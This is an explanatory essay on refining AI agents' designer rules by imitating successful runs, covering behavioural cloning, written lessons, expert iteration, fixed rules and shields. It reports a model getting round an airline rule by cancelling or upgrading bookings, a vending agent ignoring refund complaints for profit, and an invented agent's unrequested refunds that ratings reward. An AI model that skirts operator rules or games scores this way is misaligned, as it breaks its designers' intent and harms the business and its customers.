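# Refining a designer's rules by imitating successful agents

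## Designer's rules, unscripted success and imitation

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or editing a file, and chooses each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The designer's rules are the instructions that the people who build an agent give it in advance, including its role, the actions it may take and the procedures it should follow. These rules never cover everything, so the agent also does things that the rules don't prescribe and the designers didn't foresee, and some of this unscripted behaviour succeeds. Designers can then have the agent imitate that behaviour, either by training it on records of its successful attempts or by writing down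 what seems to have made them succeed and giving it the text next time. Either way, the agent is then guided by both the designer's rules and its past successes, which can conflict.

### A refund agent and its log

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a test built from simulated customer-service conversations, provides an example of designer's rules. Its prompt gives the model the role of a customer service agent. In each turn, the model may either message the user or call a tool (run a function such as an order lookup), but not both. It must always follow the company's rules, which come next in the prompt.

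Take an invented shop with a much shorter set of rules. Its agent must ask for a receipt before granting a refund, refund purchases up to 30 days old, and pass anyone who threatens legal action to a member of staff. After each conversation the customer gives one to five stars, and the shop's software files the stars with a record of the conversation. Four entries from the log:

| Run | What the customer wanted | What the agent did | Stars |
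|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refund for a kettle bought 12 days ago; receipt lost | Looked up the order by email address, confirmed the date, refunded | 5 |
| 2 | News of a late parcel | Asked for the receipt, apologised, and refunded the full price, though the customer had not asked for a refund | 5 |
| 3 | A refund for a lamp bought 10 days ago; receipt lost | Asked for the receipt three times until the customer gave up | 1 |
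| 4 | A refund for a coat bought 45 days ago | Explained the 30-day limit and declined | 2 |

The agent's behaviour in runs 1 and 2 was unscripted, and both customers gave five stars. In run 1 the agent broke the receipt rule as written but served its purpose, because the shop wants a receipt only as proof of purchase and the order record proves the same thing. In run 2 the agent followed every rule but gave money away by refunding a customer who had not asked. The shop had no rule against this because nobody there had imagined an agent doing it.

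Each row is a run, which is one attempt at a task, recorded as the sequence of what the agent saw and did (research papers mostly call this a "trajectory"). The stars show the run's score, a number or pass/fail verdict from a test, a user rating or a reward function, which is a formula that assigns numbers to outcomes. In machine learning, a policy is the function that maps an agent's situation to its next action. It may return a single action or a probability for each possible one (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Customer-service benchmarks also use "policy" for the company's written rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) defines a policy as the rules, constraints and procedures that govern the agent in a given domain. These are designer's rules, whereas the agent's policy in the technical sense is how it actually acts when given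 them.

Scores differ in how much they reflect the designer's rules. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the check in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A run passes if the database ends in exactly the correct state for the task and the agent's messages contain the required information. The company's rules are copied word for word into the agent's prompt, and according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an agent that breaks any of them scores zero, even if the customer got what they asked for. That seems slightly too strong, since a breach fails the run only if it shows up in the database or the messages. Still, a τ-bench score reflects a good part of the designer's rules. The shop's star ratings don't reflect them at all, and a customer who receives an unexpected refund has little reason to give a low rating.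 A score based on money has the opposite fault, because it rewards withholding refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that an agent running a simulated vending business reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

Real models also find paths that the rule-writers missed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a published account of tests on the late-2025 model) describes one case. The airline rules in the benchmark τ²-Bench forbid changes to basic economy bookings, but the model found two ways around this. It either cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, or upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights under the rules for the higher cabin. The benchmark's correct answer was a refusal, so these runs were marked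 as failures.

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" but said that in other contexts similar clever paths could count as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The system card described a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An airline would have to decide what its rule was for before copying the trick or preventing it.

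### Behavioural cloning

Imitation means making an agent act as in recorded runs, by training it on those runs or giving it the runs as examples or rules. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the first successes of imitation learning. ALVINN was a small neural network from 1988 that learned to drive a vehicle by mapping camera images to driving actions.

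The plainest method is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning: predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on programs that learn the video game StarCraft II from recorded games, writes the objective as a sum of log-probabilities and remarks on its likeness to language-model training. *Agent Q* (2024) uses the same sum for a language agent. Written out for a whole log, it is

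$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs in the log and $T_i$ is the number of actions in run $i$. The history $h_{i,t}$ is everything the agent could see before its $t$-th action in that run, namely the designer's rules, the customer's messages and the results of earlier lookups. The agent then took action $a_{i,t}$, and $\pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$ is the probability that a candidate policy $\pi$ gives to that action. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the sum, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the result. Because of the logarithm, giving a recorded action a low probability reduces the sum sharply. If the model initially gives the order lookup in run 1 a probability of 0.2, that step contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61; if training raises the probability to 0.9, the step contributes about −0.11.

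The stars appear nowhere in this formula. A plain clone of the shop's log learns the stonewalling in run 3 along with everything else. The usual remedy is to keep only the runs that scored above a threshold:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\rho} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i > \rho] \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

$R_i$ is the score of run $i$, $\rho$ (rho) is the threshold the designers pick, and $\mathbf{1}[R_i > \rho]$ equals 1 if the run beats the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Aviary* (2024), which trains language agents on scientific tasks, applies the filter in a loop known as expert iteration. Each round collects runs from the current model, drops those at or below the threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest (that is, trains it a little further).

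Filtering the runs improves the model trained on them. *AgentTuning* (2023) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on runs by GPT-4, with and without the filter. The filter raised the score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the kinds of task that appeared in training and from 0.47 to 0.65 on kinds that did not. Training on filtered runs is still used as a baseline. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) has a robot-control model attempt each task 30 times, trains it on only the successful attempts, and compares a newer method with the result.

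A model that trains only on its own best runs can beat its own average, although, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, copying an expert is not generally a way to surpass one. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) link this kind of training to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise its expected score. They observe that when successes are sparse and each run either passes or fails, the filtered sum amounts to a lower bound on that expected score.

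Let $x$ be the probability of a run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The new policy's expected score is the old policy's average of $xR$, and since $x \geq 1 + \log x$, that average is at least the average of $R(1 + \log x)$. With $R$ equal to 1 or 0, training can change this lower bound only through the summed log-probability of the successful runs. The bound is exact when the two policies are identical and loosens as they move apart. Qin and Springenberg offer a reweighted variant that tightens it.

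A shop that trains its agent to imitate its best-rated conversations is in effect optimising for star ratings. With a threshold of three stars, the filter keeps runs 1 and 2, so the agent learns the unrequested refund as strongly as the order lookup. The filter also discards run 4, the only correct refusal in the log.

Another difficulty is that the filter passes or rejects whole runs, while training copies every step. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes coding runs that passed all their tests but contained long stretches of near-identical file reads. Training on such runs could severely degrade the model. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), the unwanted habit was talking over the user. Keeping only runs in which the agent said at most 120 words before its final answer lowered the median only from 101 words to 97, because the surviving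 runs were close to the cap and the model copied them.

### Weights and written lessons

Behavioural cloning stores the copied behaviour in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each training step slightly changes many of them. After training on runs 1 and 2, neither the order lookup nor the unrequested refund is stored in a single weight, so nobody at the shop can read the weights to see what the agent has learned, or delete the half they dislike. They can only watch how it behaves and retrain it if the refunds appear.

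The alternative is a lesson, which is a rule in words or code that someone extracts from past runs for later use. An employee, or a second model, might read the two five-star conversations and write "If the customer has no receipt, look up the order by email address" and "If the customer is unhappy about a delay, refund the order". A manager who reads the list will delete the second line, and the next conversation starts without it. Designers can also paste whole past runs into the prompt as examples, which a person can also remove. Robotics researchers have long had a similar choice. Osa and colleagues list both symbolic descriptions of a task and direct mappings from situations to actions as ways to represent what the expert did.

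The airline case gives some evidence that rewording a rule can be enough to change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic made the rule more explicit, stating that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification, the workaround disappeared. That was one behaviour in one simulated airline, and the text was a designer's rule, but a written lesson also reaches the model as text. A model may still disregard a line of text, and a readable lesson can be wrong. "Refund the order" is a plausible summary of a five-star run, but it harms the shop until somebody reviews the list of lessons with the shop's interests in mind. Training the weights can also pass on habits of tone and timing that nobody would manage to put into a sentence.

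### Why designers want both

Some of what a designer knows will never show up in a score. The shop passes any legal threat it receives to its staff because a careless reply could lead to a lawsuit, a risk that customers' star ratings do not record. A written rule covers such threats from the first day, but they are rare, and if the log contains none, a cloned agent has no example to copy when the first one arrives. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis name this as one of the method's main weaknesses, because once the agent is in a situation that the recordings do not cover, small errors accumulate and carry it further from anything it has seen.

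Runs contain know-how that designers cannot spell out. Osa and colleagues observe that experts can often demonstrate a task they cannot program. The closest real counterpart to the invented shop is a large software firm described in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). The study covered 5,172 human support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from a language model during their chats. The model's makers had fine-tuned it on past conversations, with labels for whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the firm regarded that worker as a top performer. The best workers differed from the rest in ways that are hard to write into a manual. For instance, they asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but saved time spent on the wrong problem.

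With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more, and judging by their chats, they began to write more like the skilled workers. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

After fine-tuning the model to imitate, its makers trained it further to favour replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language, so it learned the designers' own preferences as well as the copied behaviour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two. The workers could also edit or ignore each suggestion, so the study is good evidence that a model can learn know-how from runs, but much weaker evidence about an agent that issues refunds by itself.

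A designer who wants to use both rules and successful runs must still decide which should give way when they conflict, as the receipt rule and run 1 do. In one approach, the designer writes no rules and supplies only a goal and a score, and the agent adopts whatever keeps succeeding. In a second, the designer's rules are binding, so the agent may copy a successful run only if that run broke no rule. In a third, the designer treats the rules as a draft to correct using successful runs, which makes run 1 a reason to rewrite the receipt rule.

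## The case for letting successful behaviour write the rules

A designer who gives an agent only a goal and a score hopes it will learn better rules from its successes than people can write in advance. The refund agent shows why someone might try this. Its designers wrote three rules, and the receipt rule would have served the customer badly in the first conversation in the log.

Larger jobs make the problem worse. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose designers fix the whole workflow in advance, so that one departure from the expected path can make the entire process fail. Designers can make the workflow less rigid by writing skills, which are stored packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a class of tasks. The agent then plans its own steps but still depends on the quality of the skills. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues,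 2026) objects that writing skills by hand takes a great deal of expertise and cannot keep up with the variety of tasks agents meet.

Asking experts for more rules may not help much either, since they can often demonstrate skills they cannot explain. A log of their work captures these skills and grows with every task, without anyone having to write new rules.

David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the general argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They grant that human-made data has taken language models a long way (Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*). In the next phase, they expect AI systems to rely less and less on such data and to improve by gathering their own from the world, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across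 the web*. VentureBeat connects this with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject, which is the kind of knowledge a refund agent's rulebook contains.

The paper gives reasons for its forecast but reports no test comparing agents with and without rulebooks. It also gives more support to an agent learning from its own successful runs than to one copying a firm's best employees, whose chats are human data too. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes systems that learn from "their own interactions and observations".

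### Control rules from pilots' logs

Researchers first extracted rules from successful behaviour by recording people. Around 1990 Donald Michie and colleagues did this for pole balancing, and others followed with cranes and aircraft. They called the resulting controllers clones. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes cloning pilots in a flight simulator, and *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) sets out the method in detail.

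Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged the action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time. The log held about 90,000 events. The researchers then ran C4.5, a program that turns examples into a decision tree, a set of nested if-then tests. They built 28 trees for each pilot, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. They treated each pilot separately because pilots fly the same plan in different ways.

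Some of the trees were short enough to read at a glance. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off was to hold the nose level if it was above a reading of 4 and otherwise, once the plane was moving, to pull the stick back hard. To keep the rules short, the researchers pruned each tree step by step, testing it in the simulator each time, until it could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest version that could.

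The clones flew very smoothly, and sometimes better than the pilots they imitated. Bratko (1997), reviewing such studies, calls it the "clean-up effect" when a clone outperforms its original. Bain and Sammut attribute the effect to pruning. A pilot's log contains many spurious movements, made through inconsistency or to correct a lapse of attention, that have no regular relation to the state of the aircraft. Pruning removes the branches that account only for these movements.

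A clone can outperform the operator it imitates when the operator's mistakes vary. Suppose an operator chooses correctly nine times in ten in every situation and makes a different mistake each time. The operator will get twenty steps in a row right only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), while a clone that takes the operator's most common action in each situation will always get them right. But if the operator makes the same mistake every time in some situation, that mistake is the most common action there, and the clone learns it. Language models also benefit less when they sample each action from the probabilities they have learned, because they reproduce some of the scattered mistakes.

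The same studies found that clones were brittle. The rules linked situations directly to actions without stating what the actions were for. Bain and Sammut report that when an aircraft got into a state that none of the recordings covered, the clone could fail entirely because it had no goal from which to work out a new response. Adding disturbances during training helped somewhat. Many of the rule sets were also too large to understand, which took away much of the advantage of having written rules.

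The pilots' logs hadn't supplied all the rules, either. The researchers divided the flight into stages, and hand-written code determined when the autopilot moved from one stage to the next. Much of the later work added more structure of this kind. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had the program learn goals as well as the control skill to reach them. It could then reuse the learned manoeuvres on a route that also included new manoeuvres. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko learned the operator's path separately from the way the machine responds to its controls, which usually worked better than cloning actions directly. In CHURPS, a system Bain and Sammut describe, the expert also rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. A program used those ratings to generate plans that still worked when one of the controls failed.

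An agent can also learn from somebody else's run without copying it. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003), a learner watches a mentor to find out which states lead to which, and uses this to estimate the value of its own actions. The mentor need not be teaching, or even pursuing the same goal. The learner needs its own score to decide how to use the information, and today's agents usually have one.

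### From a run to a written lesson

Language models have made it much easier to get readable rules out of a log, because the model can read a conversation and write its conclusion in a sentence. Most current systems repeat a loop of six steps:

1. Run. The agent attempts a task with its current instructions and lessons, while software records every step.
2. Score. A test, a customer or a language model rates the result.
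3. Select. The software picks the runs worth studying. It may take only successes, or it may pair a failure with a success on the same task.
4. Extract. A language model reads the selected runs and writes down what made the difference, such as the order lookup in run 1.
5. Store. The lesson goes into a collection outside the model, where later passes may reword it, merge it with a similar one or delete it.
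6. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the software puts the most relevant lessons into the agent's prompt, and the loop starts again.

Nearly all of this work is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) covers 124 papers up to the end of May 2026 on collections of skills that change with use, and 103 of them date from that year. The survey repeatedly finds that it matters how a system checks new lessons before admitting them and how it repairs old ones. If all the lessons sit in one undivided list, finding the right one can get harder as the list grows. Accumulating experience therefore helps only if the agent can still find what it needs. Li also cites a benchmark in which agents used their skills often but gained little from them.

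ReasoningBank (2025) is a fairly pure example of the loop. It keeps each lesson as a short note with a title, a description and some advice. A language model judges whether each run succeeded, so the system can learn from tasks without an answer key. The system writes notes on failures as well as successes. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household chores such as cleaning an object and putting it away. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose weights they left unchanged. The agent completed 47.9% of the tasks without lessons and 55.7% with ReasoningBank. Success rose from 33.3% to 49.4% on cleaning tasks, but only from 37.5% to 39.6% on heating tasks.

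Agentic Context Engineering (2025), or ACE, keeps its lessons in a "playbook" that goes into the prompt. After each run, the model comments on what helped or hurt, then in a second call turns those comments into small additions and edits. ACE avoids rewriting the whole playbook because a model tends to shorten it and lose detail when doing so. When Jiang and colleagues ran ACE as a comparison for their own method, it raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.0% on a question-answering test and from 44.3% to 52.2% on spreadsheet tasks.

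### Finding the step that went wrong

A pass or fail at the end of a run doesn't show which step decided the outcome. The first mistake may cause five more, and a model that reads the whole record may mistake one of the later errors for the cause. Jiang and colleagues at Huawei built HarnessEvolve to address this problem. It keeps the model's weights fixed and improves the agent's harness, which is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including the prompts, skills, tools and the code that runs them.

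Before the loop starts, the agent attempts every training task with the correct answer provided. Because it could just state that answer, a second agent checks that the run uses suitable tools and reaches the answer through valid steps. The agent gets up to five attempts at each task, and a run that passes the check becomes the reference run for that task. The agent then attempts the tasks without the answers. Whenever it fails, another agent compares the failed run with the reference run, finds the first action where they differ, and treats that as the likely cause of the failure.

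In the shop, a failed attempt could be run 3, in which the agent asked for a lost receipt three times. The shop would tell the agent that the right outcome was a refund and let it replay the conversation with a simulated customer to produce a reference run. In both runs, the agent starts by asking for the receipt. When the customer says it is lost, the agent searches for the order in the reference run but asks again in run 3, so the lesson should address that step. The method can still go wrong, because two sound approaches to a task may also differ in their first step.

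HarnessEvolve groups errors by cause before changing anything, so one edit can address many failures. It also keeps groups that contain a single error, so that rare failures aren't lost. It then rejects any proposed edit that takes one of two shortcuts, copying the training answers into the harness or stuffing the prompt with worked examples. It tests the remaining edits on actual tasks.

The largest gain came on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, Huawei's own set of questions and database queries about telephone and data networks. The comparison included ACE, GEPA (which improves prompts) and SkillOpt (which improves the text of a skill). All started from the same harness and used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

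| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.4% |
| ACE | 59.3% |
| SkillOpt | 61.9% |
| GEPA | 65.3% |
| HarnessEvolve without reference runs | 57.8% |
| HarnessEvolve without grouping of errors | 68.6% |
| HarnessEvolve without the check for shortcuts | 80.1% |
| HarnessEvolve, complete | 86.9% |

Without its reference runs, HarnessEvolve did worse than all three rivals, even though it could still edit the whole harness and they could edit only one part. Most of its advantage therefore depends on having correct answers to produce good runs from. Someone can supply those answers for network queries, but a shop usually can't say in advance how a conversation should end without consulting its rules, so the answers would still depend on the designer's rules.

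The results on public tests were more modest. HarnessEvolve beat the best rival by 2.9 percentage points on questions that needed a search engine, by 2.0 on office documents and by 1.8 on spreadsheets. The skills it wrote also worked in other agent software without further changes, but how much they helped varied widely. They raised spreadsheet accuracy from 45% to 80% in one system, while accuracy on search questions stayed at 95% in another.

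### Training on the successes

The loop through weights skips the written lesson. It is called expert iteration, and it is the repeated filtering and training described earlier with *Aviary*. The name comes from work on the board game Hex, in which Thomas Anthony and colleagues (2017) used a slow search to find good moves and trained a network to imitate them. The improved network then guided the next search, so each round gave the network better moves to imitate.

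STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), applied the idea to language models answering questions. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the reasoning is added to the training set if the answer is correct. When the model fails, it is shown the correct answer and tries again to produce reasoning that leads to it. This is close to how HarnessEvolve makes reference runs, but STaR checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer also goes into the training set.

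Self-imitation learning (Oh and colleagues, 2018) decides more gradually what to copy. The agent keeps a store of its past runs and an estimate of how well it usually does from each situation. It then trains on past actions in proportion to how far they beat that estimate:

$$L = -\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\max\big(R_t - V(h_t),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R_t$ is the total score the agent collected after taking action $a_t$, $V(h_t)$ is the score it expected at that point, and training minimizes $L$. If the refund agent expects three stars from a conversation and gets five, it copies its actions with a weight of 2. If it gets one star, the weight is 0 and it copies nothing.

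All these methods depend on the model sometimes succeeding by itself. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, twenty attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. If it solves the task once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 2%. Repeating the loop can make occasional successes regular, and regular success on easier tasks may help the model solve harder ones, but a task it never solves contributes nothing. STaR's hints and Anthony's search are both ways around that limit.

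### Weights and lessons from the same runs

Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, present JERP, a method that uses each run both to train the model's weights and to edit a pool of written rules. They do both at once because written rules can go out of date as the model changes, and because training the weights on a single score at the end of a run does little to correct a particular mistake in the middle.

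For the weights, JERP uses a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model attempts a task eight times, and the training compares each attempt with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in a run more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets a value of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The model therefore also learns from failures, which the previous section's filtered cloning discards. But every action in a run gets the same value, including the poor steps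 in a successful run. And if all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the scores don't change the weights.

The written rules can still change in that case. After each group of attempts, a language model with fixed weights compares them with earlier successes on the same task, if there are any. It can add a rule, edit one, merge several, or vote a rule up or down, which changes the rule's rating. The highest-rated rules go into the prompt next time, and JERP deletes any rule whose rating falls too low.

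On ALFWorld, JERP completed 61.5% of tasks, compared with 57.8% for GRPO alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, JERP completed 64.1% and GRPO alone 56.2%. The rules helped most in longer chores. Success on tasks with two objects rose from 33.9% to 42.5%, but GRPO alone did better at simply picking something up and placing it elsewhere, with 78.5% against 72.2%. Most of the improvement came from training the weights. Reflexion, an earlier method in which the model writes notes on its past attempts without changing its weights, reached only 21.8% on ALFWorld, up from 4.1% for the bare model.

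Ye and Yu also tested a version that wrote its rules early in training and then kept them fixed. It kept improving, but more slowly than the full system, whose rules continued to change with the model. This gives some support to the complaint that a fixed rulebook falls behind, although the rules in this test came from the agent's own early runs, not from an expert.

An experiment with simple games comes closer to comparing experience with given rules. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave a small language model the list of possible moves in Minesweeper, but not the rules. After every five games the model revised its own account of the rules, and it kept a separate playbook of strategy. Its weights were also trained on wins and losses. It reached a success rate of 54%, compared with 26% for a model that had the true rules from the start but received no training. A fair comparison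 would have trained both models, so the result is little evidence of whether true rules would have helped. The model's own written rules clearly mattered within the experiment, because a version trained without them hardly improved.

### Will later scores expose a bad lesson?

A language model can draw a bad lesson from a lucky run. People who favour learning from success argue that further experience corrects such errors. They expect the system to apply the lesson, score badly on the runs that follow, and drop it. On this view, nobody has to recognise a bad lesson by reading it.

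SkillOS builds that answer into training. One model, the executor, does the tasks and never changes. A second model, the curator, writes, edits and deletes the skills. Ouyang and colleagues give the pair a group of related tasks in sequence, starting with no skills at all, and reward the curator mainly for success on the tasks that come after the first:

$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{i=2}^{|G|}\mathbf{1}(\xi_i)$$

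$|G|$ is the number of tasks in the group, and $\mathbf{1}(\xi_i)$ is 1 if the executor's run on task $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Smaller rewards encourage valid edits, short skills and text that another model judges useful. On ALFWorld, the executor reached 61.2% with a trained curator, compared with 53.1% with the same curator before training. It reached only 50.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, as an untrained curator. Practice at writing lessons that help later seems to have mattered more than general ability. The lead over ReasoningBank's 55.7% is less certain because the reported spread was 4.6 points for SkillOS and 3.1 for ReasoningBank.

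The answer assumes that a bad lesson does enough damage to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose a lesson lowers the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 88%. To detect this drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop), the shop would need about 3,800 conversations with the lesson and as many without it. Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200 of each.

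HarnessEvolve tests edits on actual tasks in batches of 40. An edit passes if accuracy does not fall on the current batch and falls by no more than 0.025, or one task in 40, on each of the previous two. Jiang and colleagues say they accept an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current batch, but they set the required improvement to zero. An edit could therefore improve nothing, fail one more task in each earlier batch and still go into use. A later comparison on separate tasks picks the best version from each round. It should catch larger losses, but like the batch test, it can only catch those its tasks happen to cover.

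The situation must also come up again before a lesson can be tested. A lesson about customers who threaten legal action might wait months for its first test, and that test would involve a real customer who might sue. In live use, evidence against a lesson comes only after it has served people badly, so the answer works best where mistakes are frequent and do little harm, as in a simulation.

Then the system has to connect the bad result with the lesson that caused it. The refund agent may have ten lessons in its prompt when a conversation goes wrong. SkillOS gives a whole sequence of edits the same credit, so a harmful skill can get the same reward as nine good ones. In JERP, a language model reads the runs and chooses which rules to rate lower. Later scores influence that choice only as far as the model interprets them correctly.

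Above all, the score has to fall when the lesson does harm. The lesson from run 2 was to refund anyone who is unhappy about a delay. If the shop tested it on thousands of customers, rarity and chance would not be a problem, but the average rating would still go up, even if the lesson did harm.

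## The case for fixed rules with imitation inside them

Star ratings would only confirm the lesson about unrequested refunds, so defenders of fixed rules conclude that the shop itself must forbid such refunds and keep the ban however well they score.

Supporters of fixed rules also argue from rare events. Suppose 40 customers a year threaten the shop with legal action, and one in 50 would sue if the agent replied instead of passing the conversation to staff. An agent that ignored the rule about legal threats would still have about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of getting through the year without a lawsuit. In such a year, its log would contain 40 conversations that ended quickly and without trouble. An agent that learned only from its successes would then drop the rule, because following it takes time and appears to achieve nothing.

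On this view, the agent may imitate successful runs wherever the designer's rules leave a choice open, but only the designer may change a rule. This works better for some rules than others. Keeping the receipt rule fixed, for instance, would stop the agent from copying the order lookup in run 1. Defenders can accept that loss, or they can keep a rule fixed only when the score doesn't measure its purpose. The second option is more plausible, and it leaves far fewer rules fixed.

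The simplest way to put imitation inside fixed rules is to take a cloned policy and delete the forbidden actions:

$$\pi_A(a \mid h) = \frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A(h)]}{\sum_{b \in A(h)} \hat{\pi}(b \mid h)}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the clone, $h$ is everything the agent has seen so far, and $A(h)$ is the set of actions the rules permit after $h$. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the clone gives a probability of 0.6 to a refund, 0.3 to looking up the parcel and 0.1 to an apology. If the rules forbid a refund that nobody requested, the software removes it and rescales the rest, so the lookup gets 0.75 and the apology 0.25. Further training could raise the clone's probability for the refund to 0.99, and the agent still wouldn't issue one. But it would then be choosing between two actions that the clone gives almost no probability, and it may choose badly.

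### Scripts with a learned part

Game developers usually script their characters by hand, which makes the characters dependable but mechanical. In *Customizing Scripted Bots*, Broll, Hausknecht and colleagues (2019) combined a script with imitation to make a Minecraft character fight more like a human. The character faces waves of enemies in a closed room. Hand-written code controlled its movement, attacks and items, and a fixed priority list determined its next target. The researchers replaced the priority list with a neural network trained on 33 recordings of people playing, and kept the rest of the script.

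The script guaranteed that the fighter would never die with an unused healing item and would throw away useless items within a minute. Five of the 33 human players died with a healing item in hand, and 23 kept useless items for longer than a minute. A perfect copy of these players would have broken both guarantees, while the combined fighter never broke either. The actual clone had too few recordings to learn from and died without attacking anyone in 92% of its runs.

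The combined fighter did worse in battle than the script it came from. It seldom got as far as the fourth level, whereas the script reached the seventh and last in 12% of its runs. Skilled players survive enemies with ranged weapons by dodging, sidestepping and shooting back, but the script had no code for any of this. The network had copied people's choice of targets, but the fighter lacked the skills that made those choices sensible. Rules can therefore be followed perfectly and still spoil copied behaviour if they control the actions that behaviour depends on.

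In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) present HALO, a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, which a conventional planning program tries to solve. If the attempt fails, a controller picks one of 21 repair routines and the planner tries again. The controller applies three hard-coded rules first. If there is no formal description yet, it calls an emergency routine that starts one; if the description contains a syntax error, it calls the syntax repairer; and if the plan passes a validator, it stops. In all other cases, a small language model picks the routine.

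That model learned by behavioural cloning from runs with GPT-5-mini as the controller. Mangannavar and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a valid plan, and they removed every step that one of the three rules would have determined. When the system runs, the rules determine about a third of all decisions.

| Set of problems | GPT-5-mini as controller | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 94.9% |
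| Natural Plan | 51.5% | 88.8% |
| Classical puzzles | 93.0% | 95.8% |

HALO's controller also costs about $0.004 per task, compared with roughly $0.18 to $0.22 for GPT-5-mini. Mangannavar and colleagues credit both the filter and the rules for the higher success rates, because GPT-5-mini sometimes mishandled the easy cases that the rules now catch. The comparison changes the filter and the rules at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

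None of HALO's rules protects goals that the score doesn't measure. They settle easy cases using little compute, and the stopping rule relies on the validator's result. The validator checks the plan against the formal problem that HALO wrote, so if HALO translated the request incorrectly, a plan can pass and still send the traveller to the wrong city. HALO is good evidence that rules and imitation can share control of an agent, but not that the rules will protect goals the score doesn't measure.

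### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a program called a shield between the agent and the world. The shield enforces rules of the form "something bad should never happen". In their examples, the water in a tank must never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A breach of such a rule always shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

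Designers can put the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, much like the set $A(h)$ above. Or they can put it after the agent, where it checks each chosen action and replaces only the unsafe ones. Either way, the agent remains free to take any action that does not risk breaking the rule.

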